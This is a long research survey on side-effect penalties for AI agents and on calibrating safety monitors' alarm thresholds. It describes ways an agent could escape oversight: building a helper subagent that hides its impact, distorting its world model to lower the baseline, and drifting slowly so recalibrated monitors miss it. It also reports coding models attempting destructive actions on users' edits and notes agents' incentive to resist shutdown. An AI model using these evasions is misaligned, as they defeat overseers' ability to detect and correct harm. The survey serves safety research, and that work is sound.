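Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) defined interference exactly in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. An agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy earns more than the baseline policy when the task reward is zero and only the reward for avoiding side effects remains. Their method rewards an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, which on its own gives the agent a reason to save the sushi. They therefore let each future task count only as much as it would have if the agent had done nothing so far. They proved that this removes the incentive in deterministic environments.

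In the sushi world, the agent interfered once per episode without the baseline and never with it. When a neural network estimated the values, the agent interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. The baseline made no difference to side effects in the other worlds. In a puzzle with three boxes, for example, the network version averaged 1.04 side effects per episode with or without the baseline, compared with 3 for an agent with no penalty. This paper returned to the inaction baseline because the stepwise baseline can miss delayed damage even with rollouts.

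*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test and cautioned that relative reachability and AUP both needed more research before use in large, changing environments. The test, SafeLife, is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. Its worlds have billions of states, and disturbing one pattern can set off a chain of changes.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP there with a single auxiliary reward. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number. That number became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how to obtain it, then 3.9 million learning its real task with the AUP penalty. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells, which the task reward ignored,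 ended up from where they would have been without the agent. So the agent trained with a stepwise baseline, but the experimenters judged it against an inaction baseline. Compared with the same learning algorithm without a penalty, AUP did as follows:

| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
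| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar |

Another agent was penalized for the number of cells that differed from the starting state, a cruder penalty than AUP's. In the three tasks where little changed by itself, it limited side effects well, and in two of them better than AUP, though it earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, it wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. A starting-state baseline would be expected to cause this in a changing world, but the two penalties also measured deviation differently, so the baseline may not be the only cause.

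The AUP results also have limits. Turner and colleagues tested the agents in the same worlds the agents had trained in, and a strong enough penalty made the agents stop moving. Adding more auxiliary rewards made side effects worse, the opposite of the gridworld result, and the researchers could not explain why.

### From gridworlds to language-model agents

These experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and used agents far weaker than today's. Developers now often train agents directly against particular side effects. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits in place. The fault resembles interference, since the agent undoes changes that someone else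 wanted, but the card doesn't trace it to an impact penalty. In September 2026, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than its predecessor to take destructive actions such as deleting data.

Impact measures have continued mainly as parts of larger designs. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks five objectives, with deference to people first, a version of AUP fourth and the task last. The AUP term uses the agent's beliefs about the world, because the agent can't observe everything. The "do nothing" action leaves the world exactly as it is, so in Nayebi's one-step game the baseline is the state just before the action. In a world that changes by itself, this baseline would penalize the agent for those changes, as the starting-state baseline does in the sushi example.

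Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP to language models. Smaller models act as overseers and score each action the main model is considering. The penalty is the total difference between those scores and the scores for a cautious baseline action, so nobody has to compute what the agent could achieve at other goals. The strength of the penalty changes as the agent works:

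$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here ℓ is the harm observed at that step, α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η is the step size. With α and η both at 0.1, λ rises by 0.09 after a violation and falls by 0.01 after a step without one. Overman and Bayati prove that this update keeps the long-run rate of harm at or below α if the baseline action is harmless and the overseers' scores distinguish it from every other action.

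The method was tested on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, the unrestrained agent's violation rate was 21.5% and its average reward was 54.0. With a target of 15%, violations fell to 12.7% and the reward was about the same, at 55.5. With a target of 5%, violations fell to 6.2% and the reward to 39.5.

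These games have no "do nothing" option, so Overman and Bayati used the available action with the fewest violations as the baseline. In the earlier work of Krakovna and colleagues, the baseline instead stood for what happens by default, good or bad, and was meant to keep the agent from being blamed for events it didn't cause. Choosing a baseline for its safety requires judging every option first, and in these games a language model did the judging.

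## How impact baselines are exploited and forget earlier harm

The stepwise inaction baseline did best in the gridworlds because it resets at every step, so an agent has no reason to put a rescued vase back on the belt. But the reset also means that once the agent has done some harm, the next baseline includes that harm, and the agent gains nothing by repairing it.

### A reservoir emptied in 100 days

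Suppose an agent manages irrigation from a reservoir that holds 100 units of water. Evaporation takes 0.2 units a day whatever the agent does. Each day the agent can release 0.8 units to the fields, which earns it 1 point. It loses β points for every unit by which the reservoir is below the baseline. With β at 1, the agent will tolerate any penalty of less than 1 point for a release. If it releases water every day, the reservoir is empty after 100 days, and the penalties are:

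| Baseline | Baseline level on day 100 | Penalty on day 100 | Total over 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 100 | 100 | 5,050 |
| Inaction | 80 | 80 | 4,040 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0.8 | 0.8 | 80 |

The releases earn 100 points in all, so with the stepwise baseline the agent drains the reservoir for a net gain of 20 points. With the other two baselines, each release also adds 0.8 points to the penalty on every remaining day, so releasing water is worthwhile only on the last day. The total penalty is highest with the starting-state baseline because it includes evaporation, which gives the agent a reason to interfere, for instance by diverting a stream into the reservoir.

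Changing β doesn't solve the problem, because with the stepwise baseline no value of β allows ten releases and prevents a hundred. Above 1.25, the penalty for even the first release exceeds its reward, and the fields get no water. Below 1.25, every release earns more reward than penalty.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) does slightly better because it divides the penalty by what the agent could achieve if it did nothing now, so the penalty for the same release grows as the water runs out. If the auxiliary goals depend on the amount of water and the designer tolerates a 2% loss per step, the agent stops making 0.8-unit releases when about 40 units are left. But an agent that can make smaller releases can keep releasing just under 2% of what remains, much as repeated resets of a reference model let small changes compound.

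Now suppose the agent could refill the empty reservoir but would lose 5 points by doing so. With the inaction baseline, refilling would save the agent about 80 points a day. With the stepwise baseline, refilling would save nothing, and AUP would even penalize it, because AUP counts gains in ability as well as losses.

### Damage that arrives later

Designers add inaction rollouts to the stepwise baseline to catch harm that takes time to appear, but a long delay can weaken the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. In the averaging formula from the previous section, lasting damage that begins k steps ahead counts for γᵏ of its full weight. If the vase falls for ten steps, the damage counts for 90% of its full weight when γ is 0.99, but only 35% when γ is 0.9.

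Even a perfect rollout leaves a gap, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with an agent that goes out shopping. To leave the house it has to open the front door, and if it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. Suppose the penalty for a broken vase is 10 points and closing the door costs 1. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts:

1. The agent opens the door. If it did nothing more, the vase would break, so it incurs the 10-point penalty now.
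2. Once the agent is outside, a broken vase is the default outcome. Leaving the door open adds no further penalty.
3. Closing the door costs 1 point and recovers none of the 10, so the agent leaves it open.

The inaction baseline is the world in which the agent never opened the door and the vase is intact. The agent loses 1 point by closing the door but avoids the penalty for a broken vase, so it closes the door.

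Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that rollouts also assume the agent does nothing after the action being assessed. The rollout for a jump, for example, leaves out anything the agent would do to land. They suggest predicting what the agent's current policy would do instead. This would help with the door, because an agent that planned to close it would get no penalty for opening it. But once outside, the agent could save a point by abandoning the plan, so the fix would work only if the agent couldn't change its plan.

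### Wanted and unwanted offsetting

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both offsetting. The agent has a reason to do them under the inaction baseline but not under the stepwise baseline. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing on the forum LessWrong as Vika, 2020) describes this as a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding offsetting.

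Krakovna and colleagues chose the inaction baseline for their future-tasks approach, which rewards an agent for keeping possible later tasks achievable. For each task i, the method imagines two agents heading for the goal, one from the actual state s and one from the baseline state s′. The task pays out only when both have arrived, so its value is

$$V_i(s,s')=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}\big]$$

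where N_i is the number of steps to the goal. If the real agent needs 3 steps and the imaginary one 5, the value is γ⁵, and the real agent gains nothing from its head start. If its actions have put the goal 9 steps away, the value falls to γ⁹. If the goal would have become impossible anyway, as when a person eats the sushi, its value is zero whatever the agent does. In the reservoir, tasks that need more water than is left lose their value until the agent refills it.

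The agent avoided both interference and side effects in the four gridworlds where these values could be computed exactly, but the exact method ran out of memory on the puzzle with three boxes.

To prevent unwanted offsetting, they suggest rewarding every state in which the task is complete. In the previous section's vase example, the agent lost 1 point for each step on which the rescued vase was intact. If it also earned more than 1 point for each of those steps, it would leave the vase intact. They think it is fair to ask this of the designer, because specifying what the agent should do includes specifying which effects are part of the task.

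Lindner and colleagues doubt that designers can list those effects for any but simple tasks, and they raise three objections to the remedy:

- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore real side effects of the completed state.
- Many tasks have no final state. Irrigation is one, and there the designer would have to keep rewarding living crops, which also differ from the world without the agent.
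- An agent that goes on earning points after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off.

They propose using a causal graph, a map of which events cause which others. Under this baseline, the agent would preserve whatever follows from reaching the goal and could undo its other effects. The vase is intact because the agent rescued it, so the agent should leave it alone. The open door was only a means of getting to the shop, so the agent may close it. This approach requires a reliable graph and a distinct goal, and they leave tasks without a distinct goal as an open problem.

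Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent plans several steps at a time and compares the result with having done nothing since the start of that window. The agent then has a reason to close the door but no reason to reverse old changes, and reversing them could hurt people who have come to rely on them. With ten-day windows, the agent would lose 440 points for emptying the reservoir. It would release water only on the last day of each window, ten times in 100 days instead of every day. The losses would still add up across windows, though more slowly, and damage that appears after a window closes would not be penalized.

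### When doing nothing is unsafe

Every inaction baseline relies on a "do nothing" action, which is harmless for a cleaning robot but not for a car on a highway. Lindner and colleagues argue that a baseline should represent a safe policy, and that inaction often isn't safe in tasks that need continuous control. The stepwise baseline is especially vulnerable, because letting go of the wheel at any moment leads to a crash. The inaction baseline also fails if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

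When the baseline is unsafe, an agent can cause lesser harms without penalty. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where the default outcome is always a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. An agent could also create this situation itself. With rollouts, it would be penalized once for the predicted crash when it speeds up, but not for any later damage that the crash would have caused anyway.

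In their later paper, Krakovna and colleagues argue that bad defaults are acceptable because the agent didn't cause them. This is a good argument for a storm or a person eating sushi, but a weaker one for the car, because a crash is the default only while the agent is driving.

People can instead choose the baseline policy. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" for the car, but note that such a policy is hard to define without referring to a particular task. Lindner and colleagues think experts could sometimes write one, though this would take a lot of time, and they call the general problem unsolved.

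Choosing a safe policy as the baseline also doesn't determine which state the comparison starts from. Suppose the reservoir's engineers choose the policy "release only as much as flows in". If the agent applies it each day from the previous day's level, a half-empty reservoir is still an acceptable starting point. A written schedule of minimum levels for each date would be a fixed reference point, because the agent's releases couldn't change it. But it would protect only the water, whereas impact measures are supposed to protect things nobody thought to list.

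### Why an unstable world rewards passivity

Both inaction baselines can also push an agent towards doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues argue this from three premises: small actions have large effects in the environment, the agent can predict those effects in detail, and the deviation measure doesn't separate harmless differences from harmful ones.

If an agent's ordinary movements change the weather weeks later, almost any action produces a world very different from the baseline. A strong penalty for departing from the baseline keeps the agent still. A penalty weak enough to let it move may no longer deter real damage, because the penalty for causing a hurricane is hard to distinguish from the penalty for an ordinary change in the weather. The problem gets worse as the agent's predictions improve. It is milder if only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have such effects.

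Designers often tune the penalty by starting high and lowering it until the agent does its task. Lindner and colleagues warn that the agent can go straight from useless to dangerous as the penalty falls. In the reservoir case, this happens at β = 1.25.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world coarsely so that small differences don't count as impact. But changes in the weather show up even in a coarse description, and an advanced agent might change how it describes the world. Lindner and colleagues prefer to compare probabilities instead of single histories. If the chance of a storm is 10% whether or not the agent goes for a walk, the walk has no measured impact, even if it changes which days are stormy. In 2021, they knew of no working version of this approach.

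This remedy conflicts with an argument by Krakovna and colleagues. They consider a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. They want the agent to leave the person alone in those cases and not to break the vase in the other 90%. Matching the overall probability doesn't ensure this, because an agent could save the vase from the person, break it equally often itself, and keep the figure at 10%. Krakovna and colleagues would rather compare each case with what would have happened in that case, but they see no clear way to do so outside a simulation.

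### Helpers that escape the penalty

The problems so far don't require the agent to work around its penalty. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong argued that a capable agent could do so by building a helper, or subagent. The argument is aimed mainly at measures such as AUP, which score what the agent itself could achieve. It works like this:

1. The agent builds a helper and fixes its program before switching it on.
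2. Under this program, if the agent ever starts to pursue one of the auxiliary goals, the helper takes itself apart, or helps or hinders just enough that the agent does as well as it would have done alone. Otherwise, the helper pursues the main task.
3. AUP calculates how well the agent could do at each auxiliary goal if it pursued that goal from now on. In every such calculation the helper cancels its own effect, so building it incurs no penalty.
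4. The agent then does nothing. With the stepwise baseline this never incurs a penalty, and the helper is free to do as it likes.

If three auxiliary goals are worth 10, 6 and 4 to the agent, an obedient helper that tripled what the agent could achieve would change these values by 40 in total, twice their original sum of 20. With λ at 0.67, the penalty would be 0.67 × 2 = 1.34. With the program above, the values stay at 10, 6 and 4, so the penalty is zero.

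The agent has to give up control of the helper, because a helper that took orders would increase the agent's measured ability. It also has to build the helper without incurring a penalty, which Armstrong considered the most debatable step. Inaction rollouts restrict the helper somewhat. They predict what will happen if the agent does nothing, and the agent then does nothing, so the helper can't behave differently in the predicted and actual futures.

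An agent may not need a helper to avoid the penalty. In one of Armstrong's gridworlds, the penalty rises when the agent gets closer to a red button, because it could then press the button sooner. The short route to its goal passes the button. If the agent first disables its own ability to turn while walking, it can't reach the button from that route, so it can walk past without a penalty for gaining ability.

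Which measures fail depends on the baseline and on what the measure counts:

| What the agent is penalized for | Stepwise inaction | Inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Changing listed facts about the world | helper escapes | helper does not escape |
| Losing ability, as in relative reachability | helper escapes | helper does not escape |
| Gaining ability, as in part of AUP | helper escapes | helper mostly escapes |

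The first row refers to Armstrong and Levinstein's idea that the agent must leave billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, as they would have been without it. With the inaction baseline, the helper's effects on those facts still count, because the baseline world has no helper. *Appendix*, a forum post on how a subagent could get powerful, adds that with this baseline the right helper may be easier or harder to build, especially in a changing world. Naiff and Goel caution that relative reachability isn't safe either, because a sufficiently powerful agent can do great damage and still keep its own options open.

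An obvious fix is to count the helper's abilities as the agent's own, but this requires defining a helper. A boulder that the agent sets rolling can do the same job as a robot, and Naiff and Goel note that the agent could also persuade a person to act for it.

Turner proposed a different fix in 2020, which penalizes the agent for becoming better able to earn its main reward. A helper is useful to the agent only if it increases that reward, so the agent can't hide the gain in the same way. But breaking a vase may not affect the agent's ability to do its own task, in which case the penalty gives it no reason to spare the vase.

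Nayebi proves a guarantee that extends to agents that create other agents. The guarantee covers the whole ranked design, so it doesn't show that the AUP term alone would withstand Armstrong's argument. That argument proves that a loophole exists in certain toy worlds, but not that training would lead an agent to it.

An agent can also game the inaction baseline by distorting its estimate of what would have happened if it had done nothing. If its world model predicts that a reservoir would have run dry anyway, the baseline is an empty reservoir, and the agent incurs no penalty for draining it. Naiff and Goel think an agent would have an even stronger incentive to distort its world model than to tamper with its reward signal, because believing that its impact is low frees it to pursue goals in the real world. They found little research on the problem. Keeping the model that computes the baseline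 out of the agent's reach would help, but someone would still have to check the model's predictions about events that never happened.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

The stepwise baseline is still in use despite these problems. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, adopted it because it doesn't penalize the same effect repeatedly and never penalizes inaction. They based their gridworlds on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for each step. Their penalty is a losses-only version of AUP:

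$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\min\big(0,\;Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big)\big|$$

When nobody was in danger, the impact penalty worked well in combination with a second reward for helping others. In the basic world, 99.2% of vats survived, compared with 3.8% when the agent had only its task reward. But when a person was trapped in a vat on the shortest route, an agent with only the task reward freed them 98.7% of the time, because smashing the vat was quicker. Adding the impact penalty cut this to 0.3%. The person is trapped in the baseline too, so leaving them there incurs no penalty, while smashing the vat does.

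The second reward uses the same auxiliary goals to estimate how much an action improves the other person's position compared with doing nothing. It raised the rescue rate to 99.8%, so the agent needed a separate reason to change a bad default. Tong and colleagues used small neural networks and left language models for later work. Their worlds didn't test delayed harm, because smashing a vat does its damage at once.

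For language-model agents, the closest recent example is the method of Overman and Bayati from the previous section. It also makes a fresh comparison with a cautious action at every step, but the strength of the penalty depends on past violations. This memory can be short, since nine steps without a violation cancel the effect of one under the settings in the earlier example. If no single release from a reservoir counted as a violation, the penalty would never strengthen.

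## Alarm thresholds recalibrated on recent behaviour

With a stepwise baseline, damage an agent has already done becomes part of the baseline for the next comparison. Similarly, when an operator keeps resetting a monitor's alarm threshold based on the agent's recent behaviour, that behaviour becomes part of the standard for judging what the agent does next.

Most monitors give each action or task a suspicion score, which may come from a trained classifier or a second language model. The operator can then score a calibration set of harmless cases and set the threshold so that only a tolerable share of them exceed it. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the 0.99 quantile of those scores.

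The highest scores in a small calibration set depend a lot on luck, so this method needs a correction. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a standard one. For a score that rises with suspicion, it amounts to choosing the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\varepsilon$$

where n is the number of harmless cases, k is how many of them the threshold would flag, and ε is the chosen false-positive rate. With 999 harmless cases and a rate of 1%, the threshold may flag at most nine. With fewer than 99 cases, even a threshold that flags none of them fails the test. The false-positive rate then averages no more than ε, as long as new harmless cases resemble those in the calibration set.

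Schirmer and colleagues tested this method on step-by-step maths solutions and on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. A single threshold did about as well as a more elaborate method that models the scores at every step, and it caught wrong solutions earlier, about halfway through. The choice of score made a bigger difference than the choice of method. With a false-positive rate of about 30%, the monitors caught over 90% of one model's wrong solutions when the score came from a model trained to check each step, but only about half when it came from the word probabilities of the model that wrote the solutions.

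The operator also has to decide what counts as one case. If each step of a harmless 100-step task had an independent 1% chance of raising an alarm, 63% of harmless tasks would raise at least one. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (*ConfGuard*, 2026) found a related problem in a monitor for AI agents that schedule machine maintenance. They set a threshold to flag 5% of harmless sensor readings, but on one dataset it flagged 14%, because the monitor's earlier decisions changed the history it compared later readings with. When they calibrated on whole machine histories instead, it flagged 2.7% across all the test data.

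### Why thresholds have to move

An alarm threshold can quickly become outdated. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists the usual causes: the users, their requests and the documents a system searches change, and developers update the model.

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that answered questions and learned from one another. The correct answers to ten of the 50 questions changed over time. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, raised an alarm whenever a measure of the group's behaviour left a band around its past average. When the band was fixed early on, the chart repeatedly raised false alarms. Recalculating the band from the last 200 steps removed most of them. Preventing the agents from changing their answers was a poor alternative, because their accuracy on the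 changing questions fell to about 20%.

A new threshold can't fix a score that no longer separates good behaviour from bad. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that judge whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. On new subjects, models or languages, every existing detector lost at least 0.15 on AUROC (where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance). One fell from 0.77 to 0.48 when the language changed. Resetting the threshold could restore that detector's false-positive rate, but its alarms would be no better than random.

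False alarms also tire the people who have to check them. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, nuisance alarms are why operators switch off the systems that monitor industrial machines. Operators therefore have good reasons to recalibrate, and last month's data are the easiest to use.

### How recalibration hides a rise in bad actions

Take again the agent that performs 10,000 actions a day, all harmless at first, with a monitor that flags the top 1% of them. Then bad actions grow to 5% of the total, and every one of them scores above every harmless action. The operator can keep the old threshold or reset it so that it again flags 1% of recent traffic:

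| | Old threshold | Reset threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions caught | 500 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| False alarms | 95 | 0 |
| Share of all actions flagged | 5.95% | 1% |
| Share of alarms that are real | 84% | 100% |

With the old threshold, the alarm rate rises from 1% to about 6%, and this rise is the warning. Resetting the threshold brings the rate back to 1%, but the monitor then misses four-fifths of the bad actions. The monitor seems better to the reviewers because their workload is normal again and every alarm they check is real.

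A monitor's threshold can also shift gradually. If the monitor recalculates it every morning from the previous 30 days, it flags 595 actions on the first bad day. After six bad days, bad actions make up 1% of the 30-day window, and the threshold then starts rising into their range. After 12 bad days the monitor catches 250 bad actions a day, and after 30 it catches 100. On a chart of daily alarms, this looks like an incident that began suddenly and then resolved itself.

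Helm and colleagues proved more generally that if behaviour shifts once and stays shifted, a chart with a sliding window can detect the shift only until the new behaviour fills the window. After that, the chart's chance of raising an alarm is the same as before the shift.

### Choosing the data for a reset

How many bad actions the alarm catches depends on which data the operator uses to reset the threshold. In the example, a threshold based on unlabelled recent traffic catches 100 of the 500 bad actions. A threshold based on recent actions that people have checked and found harmless catches all 500, as does one based on an older set of trusted harmless actions.

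Unlabelled traffic takes almost no effort to collect, but it can show only that something is different, not whether the difference is harmful. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) compared several alarms, each set to a 5% false-alarm rate, for models that process radio signals. An alarm based on changes in the input flagged 43% of windows in one harmless condition, but only 13% in a condition that badly degraded the model. A monitor that estimated the model's actual errors was more reliable.

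Checking actions by hand is expensive, so Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few human labels with many machine-made ones. At each time step they had one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones, for which a second model guessed the labels. They estimate the current error rate as

$$\hat R=\bar\ell_{\text{true}}+\eta\,\big(\bar\ell_{\text{guess, unlabelled}}-\bar\ell_{\text{guess, labelled}}\big)$$

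The first term is the average error on the labelled cases according to their true labels. The other two are the average errors according to the guessed labels, on the unlabelled and labelled cases. η sets how much the estimate relies on these two terms. The second model's mistakes appear in both and cancel on average, so a poor second model makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. This works only if the labelled cases are a random sample of the same traffic.

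The reference point is fixed at the error rate measured before deployment. The monitor raises an alarm once there is enough evidence that the average error rate since deployment exceeds that figure by more than a set tolerance. In a test with a small question-answering model, Zhang and colleagues introduced harder questions at step 200, and the true average error rate passed the limit at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for one that used only the human labels. In an image test, the true average passed the limit at step 600, and the two monitors raised alarms at about steps 760 and 800. A monitor without any labels never raised one.

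A late change takes longer to show up in an average over the whole deployment. After 200 good steps, the true average took 80 steps to pass the limit, so with the same change after 2,000 good steps it would take about 800. A fixed reference point is not enough, then, if the monitor compares it with an average that includes a long, clean history.

### A fixed set of approved runs

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes using trusted harmless data to monitor AI agents at banks. For the riskiest agents, the operator records at least 500 chains of reasoning from validation runs, and people check at least a tenth of them. A language tool turns each chain into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The monitor measures the angle between the average vector of the approved runs and that of the latest 100.

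The obvious way to set a threshold, splitting the 500 approved runs into halves and measuring how far apart their averages fall by chance, makes it far too strict. The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so the difference between the averages of two halves of 250 has a variance proportional to 1/250 + 1/250, or 0.008. The live comparison, between 500 runs and 100, has a larger variance, proportional to 1/500 + 1/100, or 0.012. In a simulation with 17 agents, this method flagged about 90% of normal agents in the top risk tier instead of the intended 5%.

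The error can be this large because the vectors have 128 dimensions, which makes chance differences between their averages nearly equal in size. A threshold set slightly too low therefore falls below almost all of them. Narayanan and Nagaraj corrected the threshold by repeatedly drawing one sample of 500 and another of 100 from the approved runs, as in the live comparison. All ten normal agents then stayed below the threshold, while the seven whose behaviour had changed exceeded it by factors of 3.3 to 8.3. The vectors were artificial and the changes large, so real agents would be harder to separate. Still, the result is relevant when deciding whether to loosen a noisy monitor, because the fault may lie in the calibration method rather than in the fixed reference.

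The approved runs expire when the provider updates the underlying model. The operator must then suspend the agent, discard the old baseline and build a new one from fresh validation runs.

### When people review only the alarms

Many operators label only the cases that their monitor flags, which gives them a biased sample. Suppose 200 of 10,000 actions are bad and the monitor flags 100 of them. Reviewers confirm those 100 and never see the other 100 bad actions. An operator relying on these labels would conclude that 1% of actions are bad and that the monitor misses none, when in fact 2% are bad and it misses half.

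Records of reviewed alarms can support raising the threshold but not lowering it. Reviewers can count the false alarms a higher threshold would have avoided and the confirmed cases it would have missed. They can't tell what a lower threshold would have caught, because they have no labels for cases below the current one. Once the operator raises the threshold, cases between the old and new thresholds also disappear from the next month's records, and the next increase starts from the new threshold.

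*Nautilus Compass*, a company paper on monitoring coding agents, describes a detector that learns in this way. It compares each user prompt with example sentences that describe good and bad habits. Users mark each alert as right or wrong, and retraining multiplies the weight of the example that triggered it by 1.1 for a correct alert and by 0.7 for a false one. It therefore takes nearly four correct alerts to offset one false alarm, and a missed case produces no feedback. Wang (2026) adds a safeguard, which accepts the retrained detector only if its accuracy on a separate test set improves. This check can detect a loss of sensitivity that user feedback would miss, but only for the kinds of case in the test set.

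The general remedy is to review a random sample of unflagged cases. In the example with 200 bad actions, a sample of 300 from the 9,802 unflagged actions would have about a 95% chance of including at least one missed bad action. It would include three on average, and the operator could estimate from a sample with three that about 100 were missed.

### A rule that keeps the alarm rate constant

Adaptive conformal inference is a method for adjusting a threshold after every observation. It comes from forecasting, where a model gives a range that should contain the true value with a chosen frequency. If the true value falls outside the range, the method widens the next one slightly, and otherwise it narrows it. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) gives the update rule:

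$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here α is the target error rate, α_t is the rate used to set the threshold at step t, and γ is the step size. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) defines err_t as 1 when a score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. In a monitor that applies the rule to all traffic, a score above the threshold is an alarm, so each alarm raises the threshold and each action without one lowers it a little. Overman and Bayati use a rule of the same form to adjust the strength of their penalty, but their rule responds to observed harm.

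Adding up the updates over T steps gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

α_t can't go far below 0, because the threshold then becomes infinite and alarms stop, or far above 1, because the monitor then flags everything. The right-hand side therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. If α and γ are both 0.01 and α_t starts at α, the alarm rate over 100,000 actions must be within 0.1 percentage points of 1%. This holds for any sequence of scores, even one an adversary chose.

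That guarantee is the wrong one for a monitor of all traffic. If 5% of actions are bad, the rule still brings the alarm rate back to 1%, so the monitor can catch at most about a fifth of them. The guarantee also does not ensure that the alarms are right. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) points out that the updates depend only on the sequence of hits and misses, so a monitor with random scores would meet the guarantee too.

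The alarm rate can also stay far from the target for a while. With the settings above, two alarms in a row lower α_t from 0.01 to −0.0098, and the monitor then can't raise another alarm for 98 actions. A smaller step size would avoid this, but the threshold would adapt more slowly. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes a version that also keeps the error rate near the target over shorter periods, though its long-run rate can be slightly off unless its settings shrink over time. Neither version distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones.

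Operators can make the rule safer by skipping the update whenever reviewers confirm that an alarm was real. The rule then controls roughly the false-positive rate, and in the 5% example the threshold stays where it was and catches all 500 bad actions. Reviewing only the alarms does little harm here, because they include every false alarm. But each bad action that reviewers mistake for a false alarm raises the threshold.

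### Changes that are too slow or too recent

Instead of adjusting to a change, an operator can try to detect it. A common tool is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small excesses until they amount to strong evidence:

$$S_t=\max\big(0,\;S_{t-1}+e_t-p_0-\delta\big)$$

For a monitor, e_t is 1 if the old threshold flags action t and 0 otherwise, p₀ is the normal alarm rate, and δ is a tolerance. If p₀ and δ are both 1%, the sum tends to drift down to zero while the alarm rate is normal. If the alarm rate jumps to about 6%, the sum grows by about 0.04 per action and reaches 20 after about 500 actions, little more than an hour of traffic in the example. If the monitor instead counts alarms from a freshly reset threshold, the alarm rate stays at 1% and the sum never builds up.

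In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict between adapting to a change and detecting it. They paired a CUSUM monitor with a classifier that learns from each new case, and changed the task abruptly. At one setting, the monitor missed 8% of the changes that raised the error rate by 33 percentage points, but 96% of those that raised it by 50. After the largest changes, the classifier learned so fast that its errors disappeared before the monitor had counted enough of them to raise an alarm. The classifier's accuracy did recover, so the operator missed only the fact that the task had changed, whereas resetting an alarm threshold removes the evidence of a problem without fixing it.

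Slow changes are harder to detect. Helm and colleagues made one of their five agents gradually replace its answers with a meaningless phrase, up to 75% of the time. When the change took 10 steps, the chart with the sliding 200-step window raised clear alarms. When it took 800 steps, the band moved with the behaviour and the chart raised few alarms, while the other agents' accuracy declined and settled at a lower level. They proved that, under certain assumptions, spreading the same number of bad answers over more windows can make the change within each window arbitrarily small. Limits fixed at the start would detect the total change, but they also flag legitimate learning. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can avoid both missed drift and false alarms against every adversary. Their proof assumes that normal behaviour is stable, which they concede was false even in their own simulation.

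Computer security researchers met this problem earlier, in intrusion detection systems that learn what normal network traffic looks like. Anyone who contributes to the traffic can slowly change what the system accepts, which researchers call poisoning. The usual defences restrict which data the system learns from and how far its standard can move. Arunkumar and colleagues, for example, add a sensor reading to their monitor's reference only if the monitor has accepted it, so only attacks that the monitor misses can alter the reference. But the monitor can also keep rejecting readings after a genuine change, because each rejection leaves the reference out of date.

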